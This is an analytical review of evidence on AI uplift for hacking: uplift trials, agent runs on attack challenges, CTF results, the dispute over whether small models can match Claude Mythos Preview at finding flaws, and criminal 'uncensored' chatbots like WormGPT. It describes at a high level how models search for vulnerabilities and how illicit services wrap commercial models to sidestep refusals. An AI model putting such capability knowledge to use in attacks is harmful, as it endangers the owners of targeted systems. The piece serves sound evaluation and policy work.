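Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts about the problems with such trials. Researchers can't recruit criminals, so students or professionals have to stand in for them. People in the control group may secretly use a chatbot, which hides some of the uplift. A company can also change its model partway through a trial. One interviewee working on a cybersecurity study noticed that the same model had started refusing many more requests.

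A small trial can also report "no significant uplift" when a model helps people a lot. Suppose a model doubles the share of people who can break into a machine, from 20% to 40%. A trial with 40 people in each group would have only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference, usually defined as one that luck alone would produce less than 5% of the time. An 80% chance would require about 80 people in each group. The median trial that the interviewees discussed had 110 participants.

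### Meta's trial with Llama 3

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested 62 Meta employees, half of them experienced in offensive security. Each person spent an hour attacking a practice machine with only a search engine, then an hour attacking a different machine with both a search engine and Llama 3 405B. The model was a chatbot without safeguards, and people copied text between it and their command line. Both machines came from the site Hack The Box, which rates them as easy.

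The researchers divided each attack into four phases, from exploring the machine to gaining administrator access. With the model, the novices completed 22% more phases and saved about nine minutes per phase. The experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. Neither group's results differed significantly between the hour with the model and the hour without it. No novice completed all four phases.

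Comparing people with themselves removes much of the noise from differences in skill. But everyone used the model in the second hour, when they had some practice and may have been tired. The researchers randomized which machine came first, but this does not correct for practice or fatigue. They acknowledge that the trial could detect only large effects. The trial is decent evidence that Llama 3 could not turn novices into competent hackers in an hour, but weak evidence that it didn't help them at all.

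### RAND's trial with 157 people

AISI commissioned a larger trial from RAND, an American research organization. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Some were novices, and others had technical backgrounds, sometimes including security. Half had chatbot access to AI models, including GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours to work on a set of challenges that included three complete attack chains.

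Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. AI's effect on completing whole chains was generally not statistically significant.

An uplift of 18 points would matter a great deal if it were real, but the trial had too few novices to tell. They were only some of the 157 participants, and even a 20-point effect is easy to miss in a group of 80. The result on the harder chains is more conclusive, because if AI had enabled even a quarter of its users to finish one, the trial would very likely have detected it.

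Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences weren't significant either. They are also hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some slower people finish who would otherwise have failed, the two groups of finishers aren't comparable.

The novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI helped more by giving them some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, than by assisting with every later step. Refusals also hindered the participants with AI. Half of them had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The group might have done better with the safeguards off.

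### Agents on the same challenges

RAND then gave the challenges to the agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that as of April 2026 the models could solve each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and intervened only when a process stopped responding.

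Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. This is probably close to the truth, because the agent needed so little from the person running it. But the follow-up tested agents, with no novices and no control group. The researchers already knew the challenges, and a novice might not notice that a process had stalled.

In one case, a model saved time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the target. RAND treats this as a warning about systems only partly repaired after an attack. The earlier model's work also makes the test less reliable, because the run does not show how long the second model would have taken on a fresh machine.

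The contrast between the two studies is striking, but the models, the software and the person's role all changed at once:

| Models | Participants using a chatbot | Researchers running an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models of August 2025 | almost no success on the harder chains | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | not tested | all challenges solved |

To measure how much the newer models contributed, RAND would have had to run the 2025 models as agents too. Other evidence suggests that the newer models contributed something. Lyptus estimated that the time horizon for hacking doubles every 5.7 months. At that rate, it would have roughly doubled in the six months or so between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. A doubling could turn some failures into successes, but it may be too small to explain such a complete reversal.

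Some evidence also suggests that chatbot users limit what models achieve. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 players at a 24-hour university contest with 17 new puzzles. The players could use a chatbot that offered several models. From 2,299 chat messages, the researchers concluded that poor prompts and missing context often limited the players more than the models' reasoning did. Many players were beginners, and 17 had never entered such a contest.

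The researchers also ran four agent programs, each with three Claude models, on the same puzzles. The best combination scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place, and cost $96. With weaker models, all the agent programs did similarly badly. An agent program seems to help a lot, but only if the model is good enough. The comparison with the players is imperfect, because they used a different mix of models and the second-place score was the best of 12 results.

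RAND's follow-up is good evidence that a newer model, running as an agent, could do what people with chatbots could not. It can't show how much of the improvement came from the model, and it did not measure uplift for novices. It also doesn't justify RAND's broader suggestion that novices will soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they can't already. The challenges had no active defenders, which RAND recommends adding to future tests.

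### GPT-5 in three live contests

GPT-5, one of the models in RAND's trial, did much better in contests when researchers used it. For *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025), Palisade Research entered it in three live events. The researchers pasted puzzles into ChatGPT or used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. When ChatGPT gave a wrong solution, they showed it the error message. The puzzles were new, so GPT-5 could not have memorized the solutions.

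GPT-5 came 25th in the qualifying round of ASIS CTF, one of the highest-rated contests of 2025. That put it ahead of 93% of the 368 teams that solved at least one puzzle, or 97% of the 715 that registered. It came 49th of 474 teams in the second event and 43rd of 518 in the third.

Reworr and colleagues describe the ASIS result as beating 93% of humans, but GPT-5 competed against teams, which can differ greatly in size and effort. They also note that GPT-5 finished between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world. This is weaker evidence than it seems because a strong team may not send all its best players to a qualifying round.

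They add that anyone with a ChatGPT subscription has access to this ability. RAND's participants had GPT-5 among their models and still failed the harder chains. One likely reason for the difference is that two of the three puzzles Palisade describes in detail were about cryptography, and a model can often largely solve such puzzles from the supplied files. In an attack on a live machine, a chatbot depends on its user to run commands and report the results accurately.

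### What contest rankings measure

Models tend to solve puzzles quickly at first and then stall. Anthropic reports that at a contest for technology companies in June 2025, Claude solved 13 of 30 puzzles in the first hour and was in fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th of about 180 teams. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025), by the developers of an agent called CAI, reports that the agent was leading a contest on industrial systems after eight hours but finished only in the top ten. The agent had some human help.

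CAI also entered the 2025 "AI vs Humans" contest and solved 19 of 20 puzzles. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), also by the system's developers, reports that CAI ranked sixth during the first three hours, after which they paused it. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports that the best AI team finished in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams, or the top 13% of those that solved anything. Both figures correspond to about 20th place. Many teams were close to the maximum score, so speed decided much of the ranking.

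The choice of event can matter even more, so a single result can make AI look either nearly as good as the best human hackers or useless. At the Cyber Apocalypse contest, CAI solved 20 of 62 puzzles and came 859th, while Palisade's own agent, based on Claude Code, solved five and came 2,496th. In spring 2025, Claude solved nothing at PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, two of the hardest contests.

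An AI entrant can also work on many puzzles at once, while a small human team has to choose. This makes some speed comparisons misleading. GPT-5 solved one ASIS puzzle in 35 minutes, while the median human team took almost six hours and the fastest took 25 minutes. But the human times were counted from the puzzle's release, so they include any hours a team spent on other puzzles or asleep.

Running models in parallel costs money, so an entrant's rank partly reflects their budget. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes a winning team that ran several models at once. GPT-5.4-mini handled the easiest puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 worked slowly on the hard ones, and another model passed useful discoveries between them.

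### Contests with AI on both sides

In November 2025, Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, a contest in which human-only teams and teams with AI agents attempted the same puzzles. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* counts 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams, which had human oversight. The AI teams solved puzzles at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams, but among the top 5% of teams the ratio was only 1.69. The best human team solved all 36 puzzles and the best AI team solved 32, though Hack The Box found that elite AI teams worked three to four times as fast.

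The 3.2 figure does not measure uplift, because the organizers did not assign teams at random. Only 46% of the human-only teams solved at least one puzzle, compared with 73% of the AI teams, so the human-only teams may have included more people who barely tried.

By 2026, it was hard to find a contest where models could be compared with people working without AI. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 benchmark contest used agents. Half of all solves came within the first 13.8 hours, down from 26 hours two years earlier, and 15 teams completed every puzzle, up from two. AI may be part of the reason, but the puzzles, the entrants and their other tools had changed too. The contest organizer sylvie writes that many players in a 2026 qualifier run by DiceGang thought it was impossible to place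 well without AI.

An AI built at the Korean university KAIST competed in the final of Codegate, held in Seoul in July 2026. It was in seventh place during the first day (김, 2026, *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경*) but finished 18th (유, 2026, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*), which is close to last, since 20 teams had qualified for the final (박, 2026, *88개국 3333명 참가 '코드게이트 2026' 성료…韓 2·3위 차지*). 유 reports that skill in combining several AI models decided who won. The KAIST system's low rank therefore does not show that it was worse than experts working without AI, because the expert teams it competed against had AI as well.

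## Can small models find the bugs that Claude Mythos Preview found?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, its main evidence was a set of old, previously unknown flaws that the model had found in heavily tested software. Within two days, the security company AISLE reported that much smaller and cheaper models could identify two of the same flaws when shown the flawed code. Skeptics widely cited this as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated, although Mythos Preview had to find the code first. Several other groups then repeated parts of the experiment, and their results depended heavily on how much of the search they had done for the model.

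### How Mythos Preview searched

Carlini and colleagues describe a fairly simple method. They first had the model rate every file in a program's source code from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. They put the program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model, in a prompt of about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies, starting with the highest-rated files, and told each to focus on a different file so that the copies would not all find the same bug. Each copy read the code, guessed at possible flaws and ran the program to check its guesses. Another copy then reviewed the reports and filtered out minor bugs.

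About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. On FreeBSD, the model spent several hours going through hundreds of files to find and exploit the 17-year-old flaw.

The FreeBSD flaw is much simpler than the OpenBSD one. It is a textbook buffer overflow: a program copies data from the network into a fixed space without checking that the data fits. The OpenBSD flaw depends on three things together: a missing check, a calculation that goes wrong when two numbers are very far apart, and code written as if a list could never be empty.

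### AISLE's test with eight cheap models

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), AISLE's founder Stanislav Fort describes giving eight models the flawed FreeBSD function and telling them that it handled login data from the network. Each model answered once, without tools. All eight found the overflow, including GPT-OSS-20b, which has 3.6 billion active parameters and cost $0.11 per million tokens. That model can't have memorized the answer, because it came out in 2025 and FreeBSD published its warning about the flaw on March 26, 2026, according to AISLE.

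The OpenBSD function separated the models much more. GPT-OSS-120b, with 5.1 billion active parameters, explained the whole flaw and proposed essentially the same fix as OpenBSD's developers. Kimi K2 explained part of it. Qwen3 32B declared the code "robust". The table also shows a later test, in which AISLE gave most of the models the FreeBSD function after the flaw had been fixed:

| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Judged the fixed FreeBSD function safe | AISLE's grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
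|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | yes | 3 of 3 runs | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | yes | 0 of 3 | A− |
| Gemma 4 31B | yes | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | yes | 0 of 3 | B− |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | yes | – | C+ |
| GPT-OSS-20b | yes | 0 of 3 | C |
| Codestral 2508 | yes | 1 of 3 | D |
| Qwen3 32B | yes | 2 of 3 | F |

All of these models were cheap, but they were not all small. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active.

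Fort argues that ability in cybersecurity is "jagged", with no model best at everything. In another of AISLE's tests, a short Java program looked vulnerable but was not. GPT-OSS-20b judged it correctly, while GPT-OSS-120b and most of the larger commercial models did not. The models' rankings did change from one test to the next, but each test used a single piece of code, and rankings based on one item would change a good deal through luck alone.

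### Hints in the prompts

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a former penetration tester's review of the dispute, points out that AISLE gave the models a hint in its OpenBSD prompt by telling them to consider what happens when the numbers that label network data wrap around. This wraparound is closely related to the faulty calculation.

antirez, who created the Redis database, objected that weak models don't really understand this flaw. In antirez's own trials, they sometimes reported the missing check and the faulty calculation, but only because both resembled familiar kinds of bug, and they could not explain why the two were dangerous together. GPT-OSS-120b's answer in AISLE's test seems better, since it included a worked example and the right fix. But it was a single answer, the prompt contained a hint, and AISLE did the grading.

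Fort acknowledged the hints and called the results an upper bound on how well the models would do in an unaided scan. Fort defended the hints by arguing that any well-designed system narrows the search before asking a model to look closely, as Anthropic's did by rating files.

That is a fair answer to the complaint that AISLE had isolated the right function, because a program can show a cheap model every function in turn. It works less well for the OpenBSD hint. A scanner would have no reason to mention wraparound unless something had already detected the problem or the scanner gave the same reminder about every function. And showing a model every function is only useful if the model can also recognize the safe ones.

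### Flawed code and fixed code

After AISLE published its results, Chase Brower reported on X that GPT-OSS-20b still flagged the FreeBSD function as vulnerable after the fix. AISLE then ran six of its models three times each on the unpatched and patched versions of the function.

All six models found the flaw in every run on the original code, for a sensitivity (the share of flawed code flagged) of 100%. On the fixed code, they wrongly reported a vulnerability in 12 of 18 runs, for a specificity (the share of sound code left unflagged) of 33%. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in every run.

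This weakens the original result considerably, because a program that answered "vulnerable" to everything would also have scored eight out of eight. GPT-OSS-20b gave the same verdict in all six of its runs, so the verdict did not show whether the flaw was there. Its explanation of the original flaw was more informative, because the model had located the dangerous copying step and worked out how much space was left. The model could apparently recognize a risky operation but not judge whether the surrounding code made it safe.

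Still, the rate for ordinary code is probably higher than 33%. The fixed function looked almost identical to the flawed one, which made it an unusually hard case, and Fort thinks the prompt encouraged the models to find a bug.

### Why false alarms matter so much

Even a model with much better specificity would raise many false alarms in a large program, because nearly all of the program's functions are sound. Suppose a program has 100,000 functions, ten of which are flawed, and a model catches all ten but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would raise 9,999 false alarms, and only about one report in a thousand would be real. Checking every report for ten minutes would take about 1,700 hours.

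The share of reports that are real is called precision. If p is the share of functions that are flawed, then

precision = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The next table keeps sensitivity at 100% and changes only the rate of false alarms:

| Sound functions wrongly flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,999 | 0.1% |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 1% |
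| 0.1% | about 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 50% |

These numbers are made up, but real false-alarm rates can be much higher than 10%. *Cyber-JEV* (2026) describes training a language model to sort flawed functions from sound ones. With one simple mix of training data, the model wrongly flagged 94.0% of 1,924 sound functions that it had not seen in training.

Mythos Preview could avoid many false alarms because it ran the programs, whereas AISLE's models could only read the code. When a suspected memory flaw is real, a suitable input makes the program fail in a way that a standard tool detects. Carlini and colleagues write that they had not yet seen a false positive on FFmpeg with this tool as a check.

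### Whole files instead of single functions

Other researchers gave models the whole file that contained each flaw. This is still much easier than searching an operating system, but the files are long. The FreeBSD file has about 1,650 lines, and the OpenBSD file has 4,461, of which the flawed routine takes up 179.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a test of five large models. Each had eight attempts at each task, with a plain request to find the vulnerability. When given the whole file, no model fully explained either flaw. On FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 identified the right function and part of the problem in two of its eight attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned the right function in seven, but only after reporting something else.

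The models did better when Semgrep gave them only the flawed function. On FreeBSD, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all recognized the nature of the flaw in every attempt. Semgrep gave none of them full marks, but full marks required details that depended partly on a limit set elsewhere in FreeBSD. Semgrep's main claim is that the models found neither flaw without "extremely revealing hints". Its results support that for OpenBSD, but the models did better on FreeBSD than the claim suggests.

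Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports much better results with two of the same models. Vidoc chose the file, had the model divide it into sections, and assigned a separate agent to each one. The agents could look at other files to check a suspicion. Opus 4.6 found both flaws in all three attempts, and GPT-5.4 found only the FreeBSD one. Both models also found a flaw in the cryptography library Botan, but got only partial results on FFmpeg and on wolfSSL, another cryptography library. The title therefore somewhat overstates Vidoc's results.

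In a third experiment, David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave three models the right files for six flaws linked to Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in five of 18 attempts. Kimi K2 found none in 18, although in AISLE's test it had recognized the FreeBSD flaw and part of the OpenBSD one when it saw only the relevant function. It proposed 21 other bugs instead. (The study's third model, labeled Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded once, but the technical name listed for it belongs to a Claude Opus 4 version from May 2025.)

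Here are the main results for the two flaws:

| Test | Model | What the model received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | Claude Opus 4.6 | one function | 8 of 8 (in part) | 1 of 8 |
| Semgrep | Claude Opus 4.6 | whole file | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Vidoc | Claude Opus 4.6 | file, section by section | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Semgrep | GPT-5.4 | one function | 8 of 8 (in part) | 0 of 8 |
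| Semgrep | GPT-5.4 | whole file | 2 of 8 (in part) | 0 of 8 |
| Vidoc | GPT-5.4 | file, section by section | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| David and Gervais | GPT-5.5 | whole file | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| David and Gervais | Kimi K2 | whole file | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

When the software around Opus 4.6 changed, it went from missing the OpenBSD flaw in every attempt to finding it in every attempt, which supports AISLE's view that the system matters a great deal. But Vidoc does not report how many false alarms its agents raised. It divided the FreeBSD file into 42 sections, so its agents also examined 41 that did not contain the famous flaw. Apart from Kimi K2, an older open-weight model, the models were large ones from leading companies, so their successes do not show that small models would do as well.

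Most of the groups had a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic sells access to its models and benefits if people think they have unique abilities. AISLE sells a vulnerability scanner, which it claims is about ten times as cost-efficient as models such as Mythos, according to The Next Web. Semgrep sells code-scanning software, and Vidoc's post ends with an advertisement for its own product. AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc all concluded that success depends heavily on the system around the model, which is what they sell. They also published prompts, transcripts or test files that let others check some of the work. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* says that the security expert Bruce Schneier, who cited AISLE's test in calling Mythos hype, apparently advises AISLE.

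### AISLE's scan of FreeBSD with a small model

A week after its first post, AISLE answered the complaint that it had done the searching itself. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a simple scanner that has a cheap model read every file in a project. The model writes a short briefing on each file, looks for flaws, and reviews its own findings several times. It can search the rest of the code for particular words but can't run anything.

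AISLE first tested the scanner on the file with the FreeBSD flaw. GPT-OSS-20b found the flaw in two of three runs and GPT-OSS-120b in all three. Neither reported it in the fixed version. This is a clear improvement on the single-function test, in which GPT-OSS-20b was wrong about the fixed code every time. But a result on the fixed file counted as correct as long as the scanner did not report this flaw, even if it raised other false alarms.

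AISLE then scanned about 35,000 files from the core of FreeBSD using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. Hundreds of findings passed the model's own review. AISLE's staff examined the top 30 to 40 with help from coding assistants and reported several real bugs. By the time of the post, a FreeBSD developer had confirmed one, and FreeBSD's security team was investigating another, a memory flaw that AISLE thinks is about 26 years old.

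This is the best evidence in the dispute that small models can help find unknown flaws without someone first choosing the file. The scanner gave the model all the code, so the model did not have to decide where to look. But people and other AI tools had to pick out the real bugs, and nobody knows how many of the hundreds of findings were correct. AISLE had also tuned the prompts to find memory flaws in the programming languages C and C++, such as the famous FreeBSD bug. It scanned OpenBSD too, but did not claim to have found the 27-year-old flaw again.

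AISLE spent less than $100 on model fees for both scans and all its tests, compared with Anthropic's figure of nearly $20,000 for OpenBSD alone. This comparison overstates the savings from using small models, because AISLE's figure excludes the time people spent checking the results, and its scanner did not run the programs or write exploits.

An outside test gives a better idea of the false alarms. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar, who sells training in this kind of work, ran AISLE's scanner with GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma 4 31B on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the famous flaw. Both models missed the flaw at first, but that single run was badly misleading. When clearbluejar repeated the failed stage, Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further runs, and GPT-OSS-20b kept it in 11 of 14.

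False alarms were a more persistent problem. Gemma's first run produced 30 findings that the scanner labeled valid, but only one was a real defect, a precision of about 3%, and it was unrelated to the famous flaw. Clearbluejar then added a stage in which the model checked whether an attacker could reach the suspicious code. This cut the 30 findings to five, and a separate test showed that the new stage would have kept the famous flaw. Clearbluejar does not say clearly whether the one real defect was among the five.

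### How Mythos did on access-control flaws

The flaws discussed so far are in how programs handle memory, where a crash can confirm that a suspected flaw is real. Many website flaws cause no crash, such as a site's failure to check whether a user is allowed to see a particular record. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (August 2026) compares Mythos with other models on flaws of this kind. It uses four codebases with 275 suspected flaws, of which human reviewers had judged 144 to be real.

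Mythos found 20 of the 144. Its recall, the share of real flaws that it reported, was therefore 13.9%. Its precision was 80.0%, which implies about five false alarms. It came fifth of 17 models and settings on precision but 15th on recall:

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 76.3% | 24.4% |
| GLM 5.2 (open-weight) | 82.6% | 16.0% |
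| Mythos | 80.0% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open-weight) | 88.9% | 6.7% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash has the best precision here but found only about one in 15 flaws. A model can score well on precision by reporting only the most obvious problems.

Semgrep acknowledges several reasons for caution. Mythos was available only inside Anthropic's own security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw, while the other models in the table had only a standard prompt. Semgrep also graded Mythos by a different method. The software around a model can make a large difference, since GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied by a factor of 6.5 across three setups, one of which was Semgrep's own product. The test therefore shows that Anthropic's product missed most of these flaws, but it can't show that Mythos is worse at recognizing them than the other models. GLM 5.2's lead is even weaker evidence, because it amounts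 to about three flaws.

Recall can also be low because a system never examines some of the code. *Antaeus* (2026) tested several systems on 35 flaws in program logic. Agents that chose where to look examined only some of the functions. The paper's own system examined every function under consideration and found 20 of the 35 flaws, compared with 13 for the best alternative, but it raised more false alarms than the agents did.

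### What small models were shown to do

Small models can recognize some serious flaws in real software when a person or a scanner gives them the relevant code. In a larger AISLE study, *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) gave ten small or inexpensive models the files containing 95 flaws that AISLE's systems had previously found. With four passes over each file, the best model found 65 of the flaws, GPT-OSS-120b found 52 and GPT-OSS-20b found 40.

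The models did far worse on the kind of software in Anthropic's examples. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript programs but only 31% of those in C, the main language of operating systems. An AI system had already found all 95 flaws, so they are probably easier for AI to find than the average flaw. Simecek and colleagues, who all worked for or with AISLE, point out that the study measures only recall, because every file contained a known flaw and nobody checked whether the other findings were real.

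None of this shows that a small model can match Mythos Preview at searching a large project. No one reported a small model finding the OpenBSD flaw without a hint, and the scans that started from whole files produced long lists of doubtful findings. AISLE later claimed to match Mythos at discovery, and Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* lists three published FreeBSD flaws each for AISLE and Anthropic. But AISLE's main system uses a range of models, including some of Anthropic's, so the tally doesn't show what small models can do.

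It is also uncertain how far ahead of other large models Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. The security company XBOW, which had access to it, called it substantially better than earlier models at finding them, especially when it could read the source code. Epoch AI was less sure, because companies had also begun spending much more on the search, but it found better evidence that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a structured system that found new flaws using Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1, so other models could also find unknown flaws, though these three are not small.

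The gap is clearest in exploitation. AISLE told its models which defenses FreeBSD lacked and asked how someone might exploit the flaw. Several gave plausible plans, but AISLE did not try to carry them out, and Fort said explicitly that the test did not show that open models could build the attack. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic's main concern was Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, which AISLE did not test. ExploitBench measures that ability more directly, and even GPT-5.5 was far behind Mythos Preview on it.

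## Claims of hacking ability checked against real events

In a test, researchers know how often a model tried and how often it failed. Reports of real use rarely give either number, but they are the source of some of the most repeated claims about AI hacking, including those about criminal chatbots in 2023 and thousands of software flaws in 2026.

### WormGPT and its successors

In the summer of 2023, a seller on Hack Forums began offering WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals. The seller advertised help with anything illegal and told one forum member that its malware would almost certainly get past most antivirus programs. Security Boulevard's *WormGPT* (2023), a post by the security company SlashNext, drew wide attention to the chatbot. SlashNext, which sells protection against fraudulent emails, had asked WormGPT to write an email pressing an account manager to pay a fake invoice, and found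 the result "remarkably persuasive". The post does not describe any test of malware or exploits.

WormGPT's maker told Krebs on Security (2023) that it ran on GPT-J, the small open-weight model that had done poorly on HumanEval's easy programming problems. The maker said only its large dataset distinguished WormGPT from other uncensored AI. Extra training on malware may have helped, since the small Codex models had gained a lot from specializing in code. Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) could not check this for *Malla* because they paid for WormGPT but never received access, and other buyers had the same complaint. The researchers traced 84 payments, worth $28,325, made to WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses in less than two months.

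Lin and colleagues did get access to nine similar services, and gave them requests that the sellers had used in their advertising. When they asked for malicious code, between 5% and 67% of the answers contained code that compiled, depending on the service. Price was a poor guide to quality, as the rate was 22% for BadGPT, which cost $120 a month, and 57% for Evil-GPT, which cost $10.

The researchers also asked the services for exploits for two known vulnerabilities in VICIdial, a program for call centers. The services wrote 50, of which 22 compiled and none worked. Only five of the 22 contained the right kind of attack, and many of the others just printed a description of the vulnerability or fetched a web page about it. Seven of 39 exploits did work on a training site with deliberate, textbook flaws, so the services could apparently reproduce a standard attack but not adapt it to a particular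 program. In a survey, 83 people recognized 78% of the services' fraudulent emails, compared with 69% of fraudulent emails from before the chatbot era.

Most of these services were not new models at all. Lin and colleagues identified the model behind seven of them, and six used OpenAI's models. Sancho and Ciancaglini, in *Hype vs. Reality*, think WormGPT was probably the only custom model on Hack Forums. Its maker closed it in August 2023, blaming media attention, but other sellers reused the name:

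| Tool | Advertised as | Model behind it | What researchers got from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two later "WormGPTs", 2024 and 2025 | uncensored AI | Mixtral and Grok | fraudulent emails, a password-stealing script |
| WormGPT 4, 2025 | AI "without boundaries" | undisclosed | a ransom note, a basic ransomware script |
| KawaiiGPT, 2025 | a custom-built model | unconfirmed | basic scripts for lateral movement and stealing email |
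| Xanthorox | custom models on its own servers | commercial products, including Gemini | – |

The first row comes from CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*, which describes tests by the company Cato Networks. Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* describes Xanthorox's advertising, including the claim that the tool did not depend on other companies' models. Google investigated and found that it did depend on them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*.

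Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT and concluded that such tools let novices launch attacks that used to require expertise. This conclusion goes well beyond the test results. Unit 42 describes the ransomware script as "rudimentary" in its captions, and someone who has the script still has to break into a machine before running it. Unit 42 cites a Telegram channel with 571 subscribers and KawaiiGPT's self-reported count of more than 500 registered users as signs of demand, but neither figure shows that anyone carried out an attack.

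A tool that only passes requests to another company's model can be about as capable as that model, as long as the model answers them. The failure of all 50 exploits in 2023 is therefore good evidence about services built on GPT-3.5 and its relatives, but little evidence about a similar service built on a 2026 model.

The best evidence on whether criminals found the tools useful comes from their own conversations. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) collected 97,895 AI-related discussions from cybercrime forums, dating from November 2022 to December 2025, and read more than 3,000 closely. They found a lot of interest in criminal chatbots but no significant evidence that beginners had succeeded with them. One seller admitted that the product was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

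People who could already program found that ordinary chatbots saved them time, mostly on generic code. When the commercial services became harder to misuse, some forum members turned to open-weight models they could run themselves, but these were slower and generally much worse. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new vulnerability.

People who had found a profitable method might have kept it to themselves. Hughes and colleagues accept this but argue that a working method would also have brought its owner customers and prestige, so some trace of it should have appeared. This argument is reasonable for the forums they studied but much weaker for government hackers, who have no reason to advertise and whom the study did not cover.

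### The 80% ransomware figure

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) was subtitled "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven". Two of its four authors were at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and two worked for the security company Safe Security. The exact figure was 80.83% of about 2,800 attacks. In September, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) repeated the figure as fact, adding that it came from real-world data for 2023 and 2024 and that attackers were using agents to run whole ransomware campaigns.

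Security researchers began criticizing the paper publicly in October. The paper cited advisories from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, as evidence. Gooding (2025) points out in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of those advisories mention AI. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who responds to ransomware attacks professionally, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, mocked the paper's methods. MIT had taken the paper offline by October 31, and The Register reported that MIT Sloan had withdrawn it.

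The claim about agents was also implausible given what models could do at the time. GPT-4o, from 2024, made very little progress in AISI's simulated attack on a company network. Some criminals may have had better software around their models than the researchers did, but it is hard to believe they used it in more than 2,000 successful ransomware campaigns.

It was also never very clear what the 80% counted. News reports said AI had "powered" the attacks or played a "significant role" in them. If a gang uses a chatbot to translate its ransom notes, AI arguably plays some role in all its attacks, but few people would call them AI-driven. Counting AI-driven attacks would require evidence of what AI did in each one, and the files left on a victim's machine often don't show that.

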